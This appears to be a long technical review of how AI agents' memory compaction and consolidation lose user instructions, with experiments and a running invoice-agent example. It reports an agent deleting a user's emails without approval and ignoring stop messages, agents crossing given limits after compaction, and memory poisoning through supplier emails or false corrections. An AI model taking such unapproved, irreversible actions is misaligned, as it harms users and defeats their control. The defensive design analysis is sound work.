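Compaction rewrites the context of a single session, not long-term memory. But the agent may later write memories from the summary, and Shah and Kathrotia point out that errors in the summary are then stored as facts. Losing information during compaction can also cause harm within the session.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that OpenClaw had started deleting emails from her inbox. She said she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction when that happened.

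The news reports don't establish how many emails were lost or why. TechBriefly (2026) puts the loss at more than 200, a number that the quoted post doesn't contain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an agent that reportedly tried to delete emails. Yue herself offered compaction as the explanation, and she was not sure that it was complete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and thought she might have missed something. Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent carried on after she had told it three times to stop, since those messages were new.

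An experiment shows that her explanation is at least plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox to review and the same instruction not to act until told to. When the context reached 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the harness compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards agents deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions.

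The summary had lost the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and 28 of those 75 (37%) ended in deletions, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so a reminder helps but isn't a reliable safeguard. The 100 sessions came from 20 random starting points with five follow-up messages each, so the percentages are less exact than they look.

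The team then tested compaction more widely by putting instructions like this one into long conversations and research sessions and checking whether the summary still contained them. On average, only 17% survived, but the results varied widely. Two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary kept almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. The team also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software bug reports, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

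In one set of conversations, about 90% of the instructions survived when the text was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer did at 100,000. Instructions near the end survived more often than those at the beginning, where users tend to put their ground rules. Calling an instruction important helped somewhat, raising survival from 24.4% to 38.3% with the best of the openly available summarizers.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of compaction from the effect of losing the limits a model was given. The five models tested never crossed their limits when they had the full context or when compaction preserved the limits. When compaction left the limits out, the models crossed them in 87% of cases.

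Shah and Kathrotia suggest that rewriting rather than shortening causes the loss. They cite a test on coding tasks in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as a written summary and cost less. Wang and colleagues' results don't quite fit that explanation, because one of the methods that kept almost nothing cut the conversation down to its last five turns without rewriting anything. The loss probably depends on which text the method removes. Placeholders replace only tool output, so the user's words stay in the context.

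Wang and colleagues propose keeping those words separately. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies any lasting constraints into a list, which the harness attaches to the summary after each compaction. More than 90% of the constraints then survived. The team also asked models to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that broke it. Models chose correctly about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, little better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. Reading the user's messages took between 0.03 and 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

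The same list would have protected the owner's rule from the nightly consolidation. Since the small model never reads emails or tool results, a supplier couldn't add a rule to the list by putting it in an email. But the published procedure only adds constraints. If the owner really allowed small payments on Thursday, Monday's rule would still be on the list on Friday, and the agent would keep asking her about every invoice. The builder would need to let a later message from the owner replace an earlier one, and to record which message did so.

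## What repeated rewriting does to the content of memory

A single consolidation can drop a memory's source and the limits on its use. A nightly job consolidates hundreds of times a year, and after the first night it works largely on text that an earlier run wrote. If each rewrite keeps a detail with probability p, and nothing brings back a lost detail, the detail survives n rewrites with probability pⁿ. Taking 0.95 as an illustrative value for p, the result after twenty rewrites is

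0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A memory that began with 100 details would have about 36 left. The owner's rule about invoices would have a 90% chance of lasting through a year of nightly rewrites only if each rewrite had a 99.97% chance of keeping it.

This model assumes that every detail is equally likely to survive each rewrite, whatever happened in earlier ones. A rule that the owner stated only once is probably less likely to survive than the average detail. The model also assumes that the job never rereads the original transcripts, and it counts only lost details, although a rewrite can also add false statements.

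In the model, the loss slows from five details in the first rewrite to about two in the twentieth. By contrast, *What to Keep, What to Forget* predicts that when agents repeatedly summarize without keeping the original, their errors will grow faster than the number of summaries. It predicts that errors will stay flat if the agent can retrieve the raw record.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured a similar process in document editing. It tested 19 models on long editing jobs from 52 professional fields. Even the frontier models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. A constant loss of 1.4% per interaction would give the same total, but the errors were sparse and severe, so the damage built up unevenly.

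### Sudden collapse

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, which it calls "context collapse". The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which a model rewrites its whole file of strategies as it works through a series of tasks. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the file had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

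Zhang and colleagues designed their system, ACE, to prevent this. ACE stores separate notes, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or harmed. A model proposes a few new notes at a time, ordinary code merges them into the collection, and a later step removes near-duplicates. The team reported an average gain of 10.6% over other methods on agent tasks.

They described only one collapse, but *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports a similar one. An agent doing simulated household tasks had 50 notes totaling 48,506 characters, and one consolidation merged them into a single note of 1,960 characters. Three models that used the memory completed 35 to 37 of 48 test tasks before the merge and 24 to 29 after it. That was still better than the 15 to 19 they completed without memory.

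### The 19 problems that GPT-5.4 had already solved

The same study contains the most detailed tests of repeated rewriting. Its best-known experiment uses ARC-AGI-style puzzles, which show pairs of colored grids. The model must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by erasing everything except the largest object.

The team chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. It then had GPT-5.4 build a memory from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, so any bad advice in the memory had to come from the way the model wrote it. In the one-pass version, the model read all the solutions together. In the streamed version, it updated the memory after each puzzle and went through the set repeatedly. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved 18 of the 19 with the one-pass memory and 10 with the streamed one. (The paper's abstract says that the model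 failed on 54% of the puzzles, but in the body 54% is roughly the share it still solved.)

By then, the streamed memory consisted of one strategy, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever was inside. This was correct for one type of puzzle. On a new puzzle that only required erasing all objects of one color, GPT-5.4 followed the strategy and got none of the ten test grids right, whereas it got all ten right without the memory.

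The result was weaker when the team repeated the experiment ten times. The one-pass memory averaged 70.0%, no longer close to a perfect score, and the streamed memory averaged 55.8%. The gap between them shrank from 42 points to 14.

Part of the fall from 100% may also be a selection effect, because a model that solves a puzzle once won't necessarily solve it again. The team's larger test supports this explanation. It used all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, and the average success rate was 58.5%. If those 33 include the original 19, as the paper implies, and GPT-5.4 solved those 19 every time, the average would have been at least 79%.

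The larger test is better evidence of harm because it includes a repeated measurement without memory:

| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After 1 round of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After 10 rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The 33 in the first row follows from how the team chose the puzzles. But a model that solves a puzzle half the time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing it ten times in a row, so luck can't explain 11 unsolved puzzles. The average barely moved after the first round because GPT-5.4 solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The average alone doesn't show that the memory helped the model with some puzzles and stopped it from solving others.

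### What happens to the text

The study saved the memory after each consolidation, so the team could follow one strategy through its rewrites. The strategy was for puzzles with a frame, and it first included a formula for mirroring the objects inside. A later version replaced the formula with an instruction to recolor the objects, and the last version replaced that with an instruction to shift them. The strategy's general outline stayed almost word for word the same through these changes.

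Memory degraded more slowly in another series of 200 rewrites. After 20 rewrites, the memory of a household agent had 42 notes on different subjects. After 200 it still had 38, but 21 of them opened with the same advice to light objects with a desk lamp, which applied to only 8 of the 48 test tasks, and two notes were identical. The memory had also lost a useful shortcut, that the agent can cool an object without first putting it inside the fridge. The strongest of the three models using this memory completed 41 of the 48 tasks at the start and 22 at the end, compared with 19 without memory. A small model, GPT-5-nano, did the rewriting, and a better one might have kept more.

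Numbers attached to a memory can also remain after the text they described has changed. In a system called ExpeL, the top-ranked rule gained a vote whenever the model agreed with it or edited it. The rule initially had 28 votes and gave specific advice about examining one object with another. After 200 rewrites it had 99 votes, but its text recommended actions that "directly advance the current subgoal", which doesn't help the model choose an action. An auditor who saw only the latest version would probably take the 99 votes as strong support for the current wording.

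The study attributes such damage to three mistakes by the model: grouping experiences that don't belong together, dropping the conditions under which a lesson applies, and fitting the lesson too closely to a narrow set of examples. The first two occurred in the invoice agent's consolidation.

### Whether overwriting is the most damaging step

An experiment restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or do during consolidation to find out which part of the process causes the harm. The model updated its memory after every puzzle for 400 steps and then tried 50 new puzzles of the same types. Without memory, it averaged 38.6%.

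| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite notes in place | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| No consolidation: raw records of solved puzzles | 76.6% |

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* concludes from this that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single step, and that forbidding it recovers most of the gap to raw records. The table doesn't support either claim. Forbidding rewriting gains 6.8 points, a fifth of the 33.4-point gap, while hiding the earlier notes as well gains another 20. The 6.8-point gain equals the first row's standard deviation over ten runs. The three middle rows have no error bars and seem to come from single runs.

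The full results in the paper's appendix are stronger evidence against rewriting. They include 12 comparisons, covering updates after every puzzle or every eight, with consolidation either forced or left to the model, at three stages of each run. The three comparisons from each run are not independent. Calculations from these results show that adding notes without editing beat in-place rewriting in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by an average of 12 points. Adding and deleting notes beat it in all 12, by an average of 17 points.

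Hiding the earlier notes from the model helped in all six comparisons with updates after every puzzle, by an average of 13 points, but hurt in all four available comparisons with updates after every eight. According to the study, a model that sees its earlier notes repeats their mistakes, but also sees where new material belongs. Updating after every puzzle gives the mistakes 400 chances to spread, compared with 50 when updating after every eight. Even when it helps, hiding the notes is impractical because the model can't avoid duplicating notes it can't see. With updates after every eight puzzles, it wrote almost five times as many notes and eventually overran its context.

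Overwriting does harm under most conditions, but whether it does the most harm depends on how often the agent consolidates. The remaining gap between notes and raw records is also less certain than it looks, because the raw records that scored 76.6% contained the solutions as program code. Records in ordinary language averaged 70.4%, about the same as the best set of notes.

The result for adding and deleting is probably the most useful one for builders. A memory log can work the same way if the harness removes bad notes from the active set but keeps them in the log. An append-only memory that still shows the agent every old note has its own problems.

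Consolidating less often also helped. With updates after every 32 puzzles, accuracy after 400 steps averaged 59.0%, no lower than earlier in the run. Letting the model decide when to consolidate was less reliable. According to the paper's abstract, agents with this choice were twice as accurate as those forced to consolidate. But in the ten-run averages after 400 steps, their accuracy was 5.8 points higher with updates after every puzzle and 8.0 and 3.6 points lower with the larger batches.

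### Seven memory systems and agents that manage their own memory

The team also tested seven published systems: LangMem, Mem0, ProPlay, ACE, Agent Workflow Memory, Letta and Dynamic Cheatsheet. It ran them with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 on AppWorld and a simulated online shop, and with GPT-5.4-mini on simulated science experiments. It reported how far each system's score after 400 steps had fallen below its peak. Every system declined in at least one setting. On AppWorld, the falls ranged from 6 to 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini and from 4 to 20 with Sonnet 5.

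Measuring the decline from the peak score exaggerates it. The peak is the highest of several noisy scores, so a later score will usually be lower even if the memory is just as good. A fall of a few points is therefore weak evidence that the memory got worse, and one combination showed no fall.

ACE had the largest fall, 50 points on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, although its design avoids wholesale rewriting. With Sonnet 5, it fell 10 points there. On household tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, it averaged 75.3% over four repeats, compared with 51.6% without memory and 91.1% when the agent was shown a summary of each past attempt that no later step merged or rewrote. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld, however, ACE had the best score of any method, 74%, compared with 66% for the full set of past attempts and 68% without memory. Small, separate updates may well prevent a sudden collapse like the one in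 2025, but they don't reliably prevent decline.

In another test, four models ran as coding agents that could freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes. The scores are based on 50 puzzles, so each puzzle is worth two points.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
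| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Three of the four models ended at or below their score without memory, while the fourth, Sonnet 5, kept part of its gain. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, had the least to gain, since its best score was only one puzzle higher than its score without memory.

### Facts about a user

All these tasks benefit from reusable lessons, such as how to solve a type of puzzle, but an invoice agent mostly needs facts, such as what its owner permitted and when.

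Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, studied memories of long conversations, which are closer to this case. They counted how often a memory changed the time of an event, or changed its status between planned, uncertain and real. In one example, a woman hoped to found a sports academy, and the memory stated that she was "actively building" it. They then followed memories through four rounds of consolidation:

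| Model | Kind of error | When first written | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Time of the event | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | Planned, uncertain or real | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | Time of the event | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | Planned, uncertain or real | 12.0% | 92.6% |

These figures are far worse than the 95% in the opening example, but they don't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the memories in the sample and the settings also changed between rounds. Liu and Zhao call the trend descriptive, not causal. These kinds of errors would matter to the owner of the invoice agent. One error of each kind could turn "The owner is thinking of allowing small payments from June" into "The owner allows small payments".

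Checking each memory before writing it may not keep out most unsupported ones. Liu and Zhao had three models check 391 memories, 78 of which the conversation didn't support. Depending on the model and the method, the checkers let through between 59% and 90% of those 78. More detailed checks could also make a model reject valid memories. When Gemma had to confirm four additional true details for each valid memory, the share it accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

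### The case for consolidating anyway

Raw records grow without limit, and *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* concedes that showing the agent all of them isn't a long-term solution. In its tests, 400 solved puzzles took up about 250,000 tokens. Tripling the length lowered the accuracy of three models by only about two points, which could be chance, but without caching, the operator would pay for those tokens at every call. Showing the agent a sample of the records costs less. On the household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76.8% with 16 past attempts, 89.0% with 64, and 91.1% with the full set.

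One-pass consolidation also did better than streaming, so the results don't show that all summarizing is harmful. A builder could write a new summary from the original records each month instead of revising last month's. Details would then not go through repeated rewrites, though each new summary could still omit some. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes a related approach that also needs the original records, in which a model trained specifically for consolidation can look them up while it rewrites part of the memory.

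Better instructions can offset some of the damage. A prompt found by automatic search raised accuracy with a badly degraded memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. It told the model to treat any strategy in memory as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicted with the model's own reasoning. That is reasonable advice for puzzles, but it would be dangerous for an agent to treat "Ask me before paying any invoice" as a tentative hint.

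### How an operator can notice the decline

An agent with a declining memory may still do better than it did on its first day, so its operator needs something else to compare it with. The operator can keep a fixed set of test tasks and regularly run them on copies of the agent with:

- the current memory
- no memory
- raw records, or a sample of them if they no longer fit in the context

If the agent does worse with its memory than without it, the operator should switch the memory off or restore an earlier version. If the memory helps but raw records help more, consolidation is losing something useful. The copies must not write to the real memory, because the test answers could end up in it.

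Small test sets give noisy results. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the operator should repeat the runs before acting on a small difference. The operator should also compare results task by task, because the average can hide tasks that the agent used to complete and now always fails.

The run without memory is less useful for facts, because an agent that has never seen the owner's rules will get most questions about them wrong. The operator of the invoice agent could write 30 questions about permissions, limits and dates, put them to one copy with the memory and another with the transcripts, and read the original passage wherever the answers differ. This would catch the line about $5,000 if one of the questions was whether the agent may pay a $4,800 invoice on its own.

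The harness can also raise an alarm when one update removes most of the text. This alarm would have caught both sudden collapses, but not the household agent's slow decline, during which the number of notes hardly changed.

The storage design determines which of these checks are possible. With in-place rewriting alone, an operator can compare the agent only with a copy that has no memory. A versioned store also lets the operator test old versions, find the one that worked best and restore it. To compare with raw records, the operator needs the transcripts or a log that includes what the agent originally saw.

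## Keeping a short current memory on top of a full record

An agent that can retrieve anything it has ever stored may do worse than an agent with no memory, because old entries remain after the facts change. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence for this. In its main test, a simulated agent chose tools for 160 tasks in four phases and remembered which tools had worked. In one phase, the correct tools changed without notice. The table shows the agent's success rate in that phase, averaged over 50 runs.

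| Memory | Success after the change |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Append-only, with every entry retrievable | 21.0% |
| Last-write-wins (a new success overwrites the old entry) | 21.0% |
| Clears everything when it detects a failure | 79.6% |
| TEPA (retires contradicted entries but keeps them) | 95.0% |

TEPA files each entry under a key for its subject, such as the tool for a certain kind of file. It counts the later results that support the entry (s) and conflict with it (f), and estimates the entry's reliability as (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). It archives the entry if this estimate drops below 0.3 after at least five results, or if less than 34% of the recent results support it. Under the first test alone, an entry with ten successes would survive 24 failures in a row, so the test of recent results triggers most of the archiving after a sudden change. When Zhou and colleagues switched off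 archiving, the success rate fell from 95.0% to 21.1%.

Overwriting did as badly as append-only because the agent stored only its successes. It kept choosing the wrong tool because of the old entry, so it rarely had a new success to store. On MemoryAgentBench questions whose input states each new fact directly, overwriting and TEPA both scored 89.0%, while append-only scored 58.3%.

The 95% figure doesn't carry over to real agents, because a fixed program rather than a language model chose the tools, and every entry had a clean key. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's success rate fell to 77.7%. On questions that combine several facts, TEPA scored 4% and append-only memory scored 8%. With a history of 262,000 tokens, TEPA scored 0% and append-only memory scored 35%.

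TEPA also seems to do slightly worse than append-only when nothing has changed. Its lead was 74.0 points after the change but only 16.7 points over all four phases. Since each phase had 40 tasks, it must have been about two points behind, on average, in the other three. Counting results is also the wrong way to handle instructions, because an owner shouldn't have to withdraw a permission three times before it takes effect.

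### When memory does more harm than good

Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition for harm. Let ξ be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, and η the probability that it follows the entry once it has retrieved it. Let b be the improvement in success that the agent gets from entries that are still correct. Memory makes the agent worse than having none if

ξη > b

Suppose an agent retrieves an outdated entry on 60% of tasks and follows it half the time, while its correct entries add 20 points to its score. The outdated entries lower its score by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, or 30 points, so the agent scores 10 points lower than it would without memory. A useful memory can become harmful in this way as more of its entries go out of date, even if the software has no faults.

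A builder can reduce ξ by keeping outdated entries out of retrieval, or reduce η by labeling them as outdated and relying on the model to take the label into account. Three experiments suggest that the second approach is risky.

Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, asked a model where an object was after a series of updates to its location. Given the ten stored entries most similar to the question, the model was right every time after one move but only 25.0% of the time after eight, even though the relevant entries were nearly always in its context. Numbering the entries in order of arrival raised this to 64.3%. When the system worked out the current location as the updates came in, the model was right every time.

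Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, asked a model 130 questions about values that had changed in software projects. The model got 124 right when it saw only the current value, and 110 right when the context also gave the old value, in the form "was A; is now B". An old value can therefore mislead a model even when it is correctly labeled as old.

Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, placed a correction next to outdated text that a model had already processed. The questions required two facts, and the model could not answer them correctly from the outdated text alone. The model used the correction on about a third of the questions, and on fewer than a tenth after 512 revisions had accumulated. It used over nine-tenths of corrections that named the question they answered. A builder could therefore write "May the agent pay invoices without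 asking? No" instead of "Rule changed". But the model accepted false corrections almost as readily when they named the question, so an attacker could use the same wording.

All three experiments used models with four to eight billion parameters. Stronger models probably follow fewer outdated entries, but they may still follow some.

### Keeping every entry without retrieving every entry

An append-only log has to keep every entry, but the agent doesn't have to read them all. The append-only memory in Zhou and colleagues' test failed because every entry stayed in the active set, not because it kept old entries, which TEPA also did. This resolves much of the apparent conflict with the experiments in which raw records beat rewritten notes. Those tasks mostly reused lessons that stayed true, so old records did little harm.

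A builder can combine a complete log with a short current memory as follows:

1. When a model consolidates some entries, the harness appends the result as a new entry.
2. It links the new entry to the entries behind it.
3. It gives the new entry an authority label based on theirs.
4. It marks the entries that the new one replaces as superseded.
5. When the agent acts, it retrieves only from the active set.
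6. If an active entry lacks a detail or the action is important, the harness follows the links and opens the original record.

Here is the invoice agent's memory after Thursday night's consolidation, in the history where the owner never gave permission:

| Entry | Text | Source | What it may justify | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Ask me before paying any invoice | Owner, Monday | Asking before every payment | Active |
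| 41 | Supplier's email: invoices under $5,000 are usually paid without approval | Email, Tuesday | Telling the owner about the remark | Superseded by 57 |
| 46 | Owner approved a payment of $1,200 | Owner, Wednesday | That payment | Superseded by 57 |
| 52 | Owner approved a payment of $3,400 | Owner, Thursday | That payment | Superseded by 57 |
| 57 | Owner approved payments of $1,200 and $3,400 when asked. A supplier says that small invoices usually need no approval | 41, 46, 52 | Only what 41, 46 and 52 could | Active |

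On Friday, the agent retrieves entries 31 and 57 and asks about the $4,800 invoice. In the alternative history, the log has one more entry, where the owner allows payments under $5,000. That entry supersedes 31, so the agent pays. The two histories lead to different active sets, and an auditor can tell which one happened, whereas in-place rewriting left the same line in both cases.

The model might still write "Invoices under $5,000 may be paid without asking" as entry 57. The harness therefore needs a rule that an entry can supersede an instruction only if it comes from someone allowed to change that instruction. The supplier isn't allowed to, so entry 31 would stay active. The agent would then see two contradictory lines, so the harness also has to check the labels before it releases a payment.

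The label has to be part of the stored entry. *MemLineage* (2026) contrasts this with Fides, a system that tracks labels reliably during a run but erases them when the run ends. If the harness erased entry 41's label on Tuesday night, Thursday's consolidation would have no record that the remark came from outside.

Derivation links also work in the other direction. If the supplier's email turns out to be fraudulent, a program can start at entry 41, find every entry derived from it and remove them all from the active set until somebody reviews them. This works only if the links are complete and the original records still exist. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping any part of a transcript that fed a memory for as long as the memory exists. In this design, superseded entries count as existing, because an auditor may need the source of an old permission more than that of a current one.

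Keeping the old entries doesn't have to slow the agent down. In Zhou and colleagues' timing test with a million updates, scanning every entry took about 4 milliseconds per lookup, while TEPA's lookup by key took 0.3 microseconds.

### Opening the original record when a summary is not enough

A summary writer has to decide what to keep before anyone asks a question. *From Lossy to Verified* gives the example of a summary that turns "severe peanut allergy" into "dietary preferences", which leaves the agent unable to answer whether a snack is safe. The paper's system, TierMem, therefore keeps the raw history in a lower tier of unchangeable pages of about 1,000 tokens, and short summaries with links to those pages in an upper tier.

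When a question comes in, TierMem retrieves some summaries, and a small model called the router decides whether they contain enough to answer it. If they don't, TierMem opens the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the other pages, in at most three rounds. The team compared this with using only summaries and with going to the raw pages every time, on two sets of questions about long conversations:

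| What the agent uses | LoCoMo accuracy | LoCoMo tokens | LongMemEval accuracy | LongMemEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 67.8% | 380 |
| Summaries, then raw pages if needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 75.2% | 4,895 |
| Raw pages every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 80.8% | 7,298 |

The token columns give the average input per question, including what the router reads. *From Lossy to Verified* reports a 54.1% reduction on LoCoMo, but that figure excludes the router's input. With that input included, TierMem uses about 46% fewer tokens than raw pages on LoCoMo and 33% fewer on LongMemEval, where it also loses more accuracy.

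The links themselves improved accuracy. On questions that the router sent to the raw pages, accuracy was 81.7% with the links and 77.5% when the system ignored them and searched all the raw pages by keyword.

TierMem can also save what it finds in the raw pages as a new summary with its own links. When TierMem answered the same LoCoMo questions three times, its average token use fell from 3,958 to 2,419 and accuracy stayed almost the same (85.1% and 84.5%). The saving would be smaller in practice because real users rarely repeat all their questions.

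The router is the weak point. It recognized only 71.7% of the questions that needed the raw pages, and it often missed the others because a summary was on the right topic but lacked the decisive detail. The problem would be worse for an invoice agent whose summary says "Invoices under $5,000 may be paid without asking." That fully answers whether to pay $4,800, so a router that looks for missing details would not open the sources, even if the summary were wrong. The harness should therefore open the sources before every payment. This adds little to the total cost, because an agent makes few payments compared with the number of questions it answers.

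### Holding one current value and its history

Opening the sources doesn't settle which of two conflicting entries is current. Qin and Lu's system, P-Mem, which stores one current value per key and a graph of the earlier ones, decides this when a new statement arrives. A model compares each new statement with the current value and picks an operation. The examples here use the invoice agent:

| Operation | Example | Result |
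|---|---|---|
| Accept | The owner lowers the limit from $5,000 to $2,000 | $2,000 becomes current and $5,000 is superseded |
| Reject | The owner says the limit was never $5,000 but $500 | $500 becomes current and P-Mem marks $5,000 as wrong |
| Contest | Two managers state different limits | The existing limit stays, with a warning, and P-Mem keeps the other as an alternative |
| Resolve | The managers agree on one of the two limits | That limit becomes current |
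| Revoke | The owner withdraws the change to $2,000 | $5,000 becomes current again |

A sixth operation records further support for a value without changing it.

Qin and Lu tested revocation with 140 cases in which a false update replaced a correct location and a later message withdrew the update without repeating the original location. P-Mem recovered the original in every case. When its old values were deleted, it recovered none. Graphiti had kept every original value but also recovered none, because it has no operation that makes an old value current again. So a complete history lets an auditor find the old value, but the agent also needs a way to restore it.

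In another test, the agent received two conflicting reports, with no reason to prefer either, and later a message that resolved the conflict. P-Mem flagged the conflict every time and answered 97.9% of the questions correctly after that message. A model that searched the raw text flagged the conflict 96.4% of the time but answered only 57.1% of the later questions correctly.

Automatically restoring an earlier permission may give the agent more authority than the owner intends. An owner who withdraws the $2,000 limit may want no payments without her approval, but P-Mem would let the agent pay up to $5,000. A builder should have the agent ask the owner before a revocation loosens a limit.

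These tests used simple, regular sentences, and P-Mem did worse on ordinary conversation. Qin and Lu asked 78 questions about facts that had changed during long chats. P-Mem gave outdated answers to 10.9% of the questions they could score for this, compared with 19.4% for MemoryOS, another memory system. But P-Mem achieved this by searching the original messages and dropping those that a later message had replaced. When it answered from its stored current values alone, the share of outdated answers rose to 33.3%, and accuracy fell from 65.4% to 52.6%.

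The small model that extracted the facts missed changes that people mentioned in passing, such as a new mortgage amount in a remark about looking forward to owning a home. A larger model caught more of these changes but still filed the same fact under different keys, so 20,141 facts ended up under 18,050 keys. When a fact's old and new values have different keys, both stay current.

Dropping replaced messages can also remove ones that the agent needs. If a user mentions one film in March and another in April, the second message may look like an update of the first. If the first is then dropped, the agent can't count the films she has watched. When P-Mem dropped messages for all 500 questions in the full benchmark, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 45.6%. Qin and Lu recovered most of the loss by using a model to determine from each question whether to drop any messages.

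TEPA depends on keys in the same way. An invoice agent needs only a few keys for permissions and limits, so its builder can avoid much of the trouble by fixing those in advance and letting the model choose the rest.

### Checking a memory against its source before use

GitHub considered having a background process clean up the memories of its coding assistant, Copilot, but judged this too complex and costly at its scale. Copilot instead checks a memory when it is about to use it. In GitHub's example, an agent notices that a version number has to match in three files. It saves this fact with a reason and the file name and line number of each place the number appears. A later agent is prompted to check those lines before applying the memory. If they contradict the memory, the agent should store a corrected version. If they support it and the memory is useful, the agent should store it again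 with a new date.

GitHub tested this by planting false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents found the contradictions in every test case, but doesn't say how many cases it ran. It also found that developers merged 90% of the Copilot coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without. That difference reflects the whole memory feature, and GitHub did not measure how much the checks contributed.

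A small test by Yadav gives more direct support for going back to the source. In each of 40 artificial examples, a piece of code had changed after a model summarized it. A model that saw only the old summary answered none of the questions correctly, while one that saw the current code answered 39 correctly.

GitHub turned Copilot Memory on by default for individual subscribers in March 2026 (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). It is good at keeping current facts correct but was not built for audits. The cited lines are evidence that a fact is true, and an auditor also needs to know which session wrote it and who was in charge of that session. Copilot deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation, so an auditor investigating a bad change two months later may find that the memory behind it is gone.

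Permissions also need a different check from facts about code. An agent can check an old memory about code against the current code. But the owner's message from Monday stays the same even after she changes her mind, so before a payment, the harness has to confirm that the message exists and that no later message from her has replaced it.

### When an old fact returns

Suppose the owner's limit was $5,000 in the spring and has been $2,000 since June. In July, the harness logs "limit: $5,000" again. The agent may have opened an old policy document, in which case the limit is still $2,000, or the owner may have raised the limit back to $5,000. In both cases, the memory receives $5,000, then $2,000, then $5,000.

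Yadav proves that no fixed rule can handle both cases if it sees only the key, the values and their order. The rule receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, but the correct answers differ. A better model wouldn't help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the cases apart.

To measure the effect, Yadav took 130 changes from software projects and fed a memory system all the old values, then all the new ones. A later run added the old values again at the end, as if the agent had reread outdated files. The new values remained correct.

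| Memory system | Ordinary change (A, B) | Old value reread (A, B, A) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search over all statements | 61.5% | 53.1% |
| Yadav's system, latest value wins | 98.5% | 10.8% |
| Yadav's system, with a guard | | 97.7% |

The guard prevents a value the system has already retired from becoming current again. This works as long as every returning value comes from a rereading. If the owner actually restores the $5,000 limit, the guard keeps the agent at $2,000. Yadav points this out but didn't test any real reversals. Yadav also designed the guard after seeing the failure, then tested it on the same 130 cases. The 97.7% therefore shows that the guard fixes the failure it was built for, but not how often rereading happens in practice.

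Counting supporting evidence, as in TEPA, wouldn't solve the problem if the system treated each reading of a document as new evidence. An agent that opened the old policy often enough would restore the old limit.

The solution is to log readings and changes as different kinds of event. A reading of the old policy has the document as its source and the document's March date as the date the limit took effect. A change has the owner's July message as its source. The harness should let only changes alter the current limit, and it must take the source of each event from its own records. Yadav warns against accepting a document's text as proof of its own authority, since a supplier could write "limit restored to $5,000" in the footer of an invoice.

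If the source is missing or unclear, the agent should keep the lower limit of $2,000 and ask the owner. Answering takes her only a moment, whereas she could lose money if the agent wrongly restores the $5,000 limit.

### Labelling a summary that has several sources

The procedure for consolidation needs an authority label for text that comes from more than one source. Giving the text the lowest trust of any input is safe, but Shah and Kathrotia point out that a single untrusted input then marks the whole summary as untrusted. If 10% of an agent's inputs are untrusted, a summary of 20 random inputs has a probability of

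1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

of including at least one of them. Nearly nine in ten such summaries would be untrusted. Consolidating them again makes this worse, because under this rule a label can fall but never rise.

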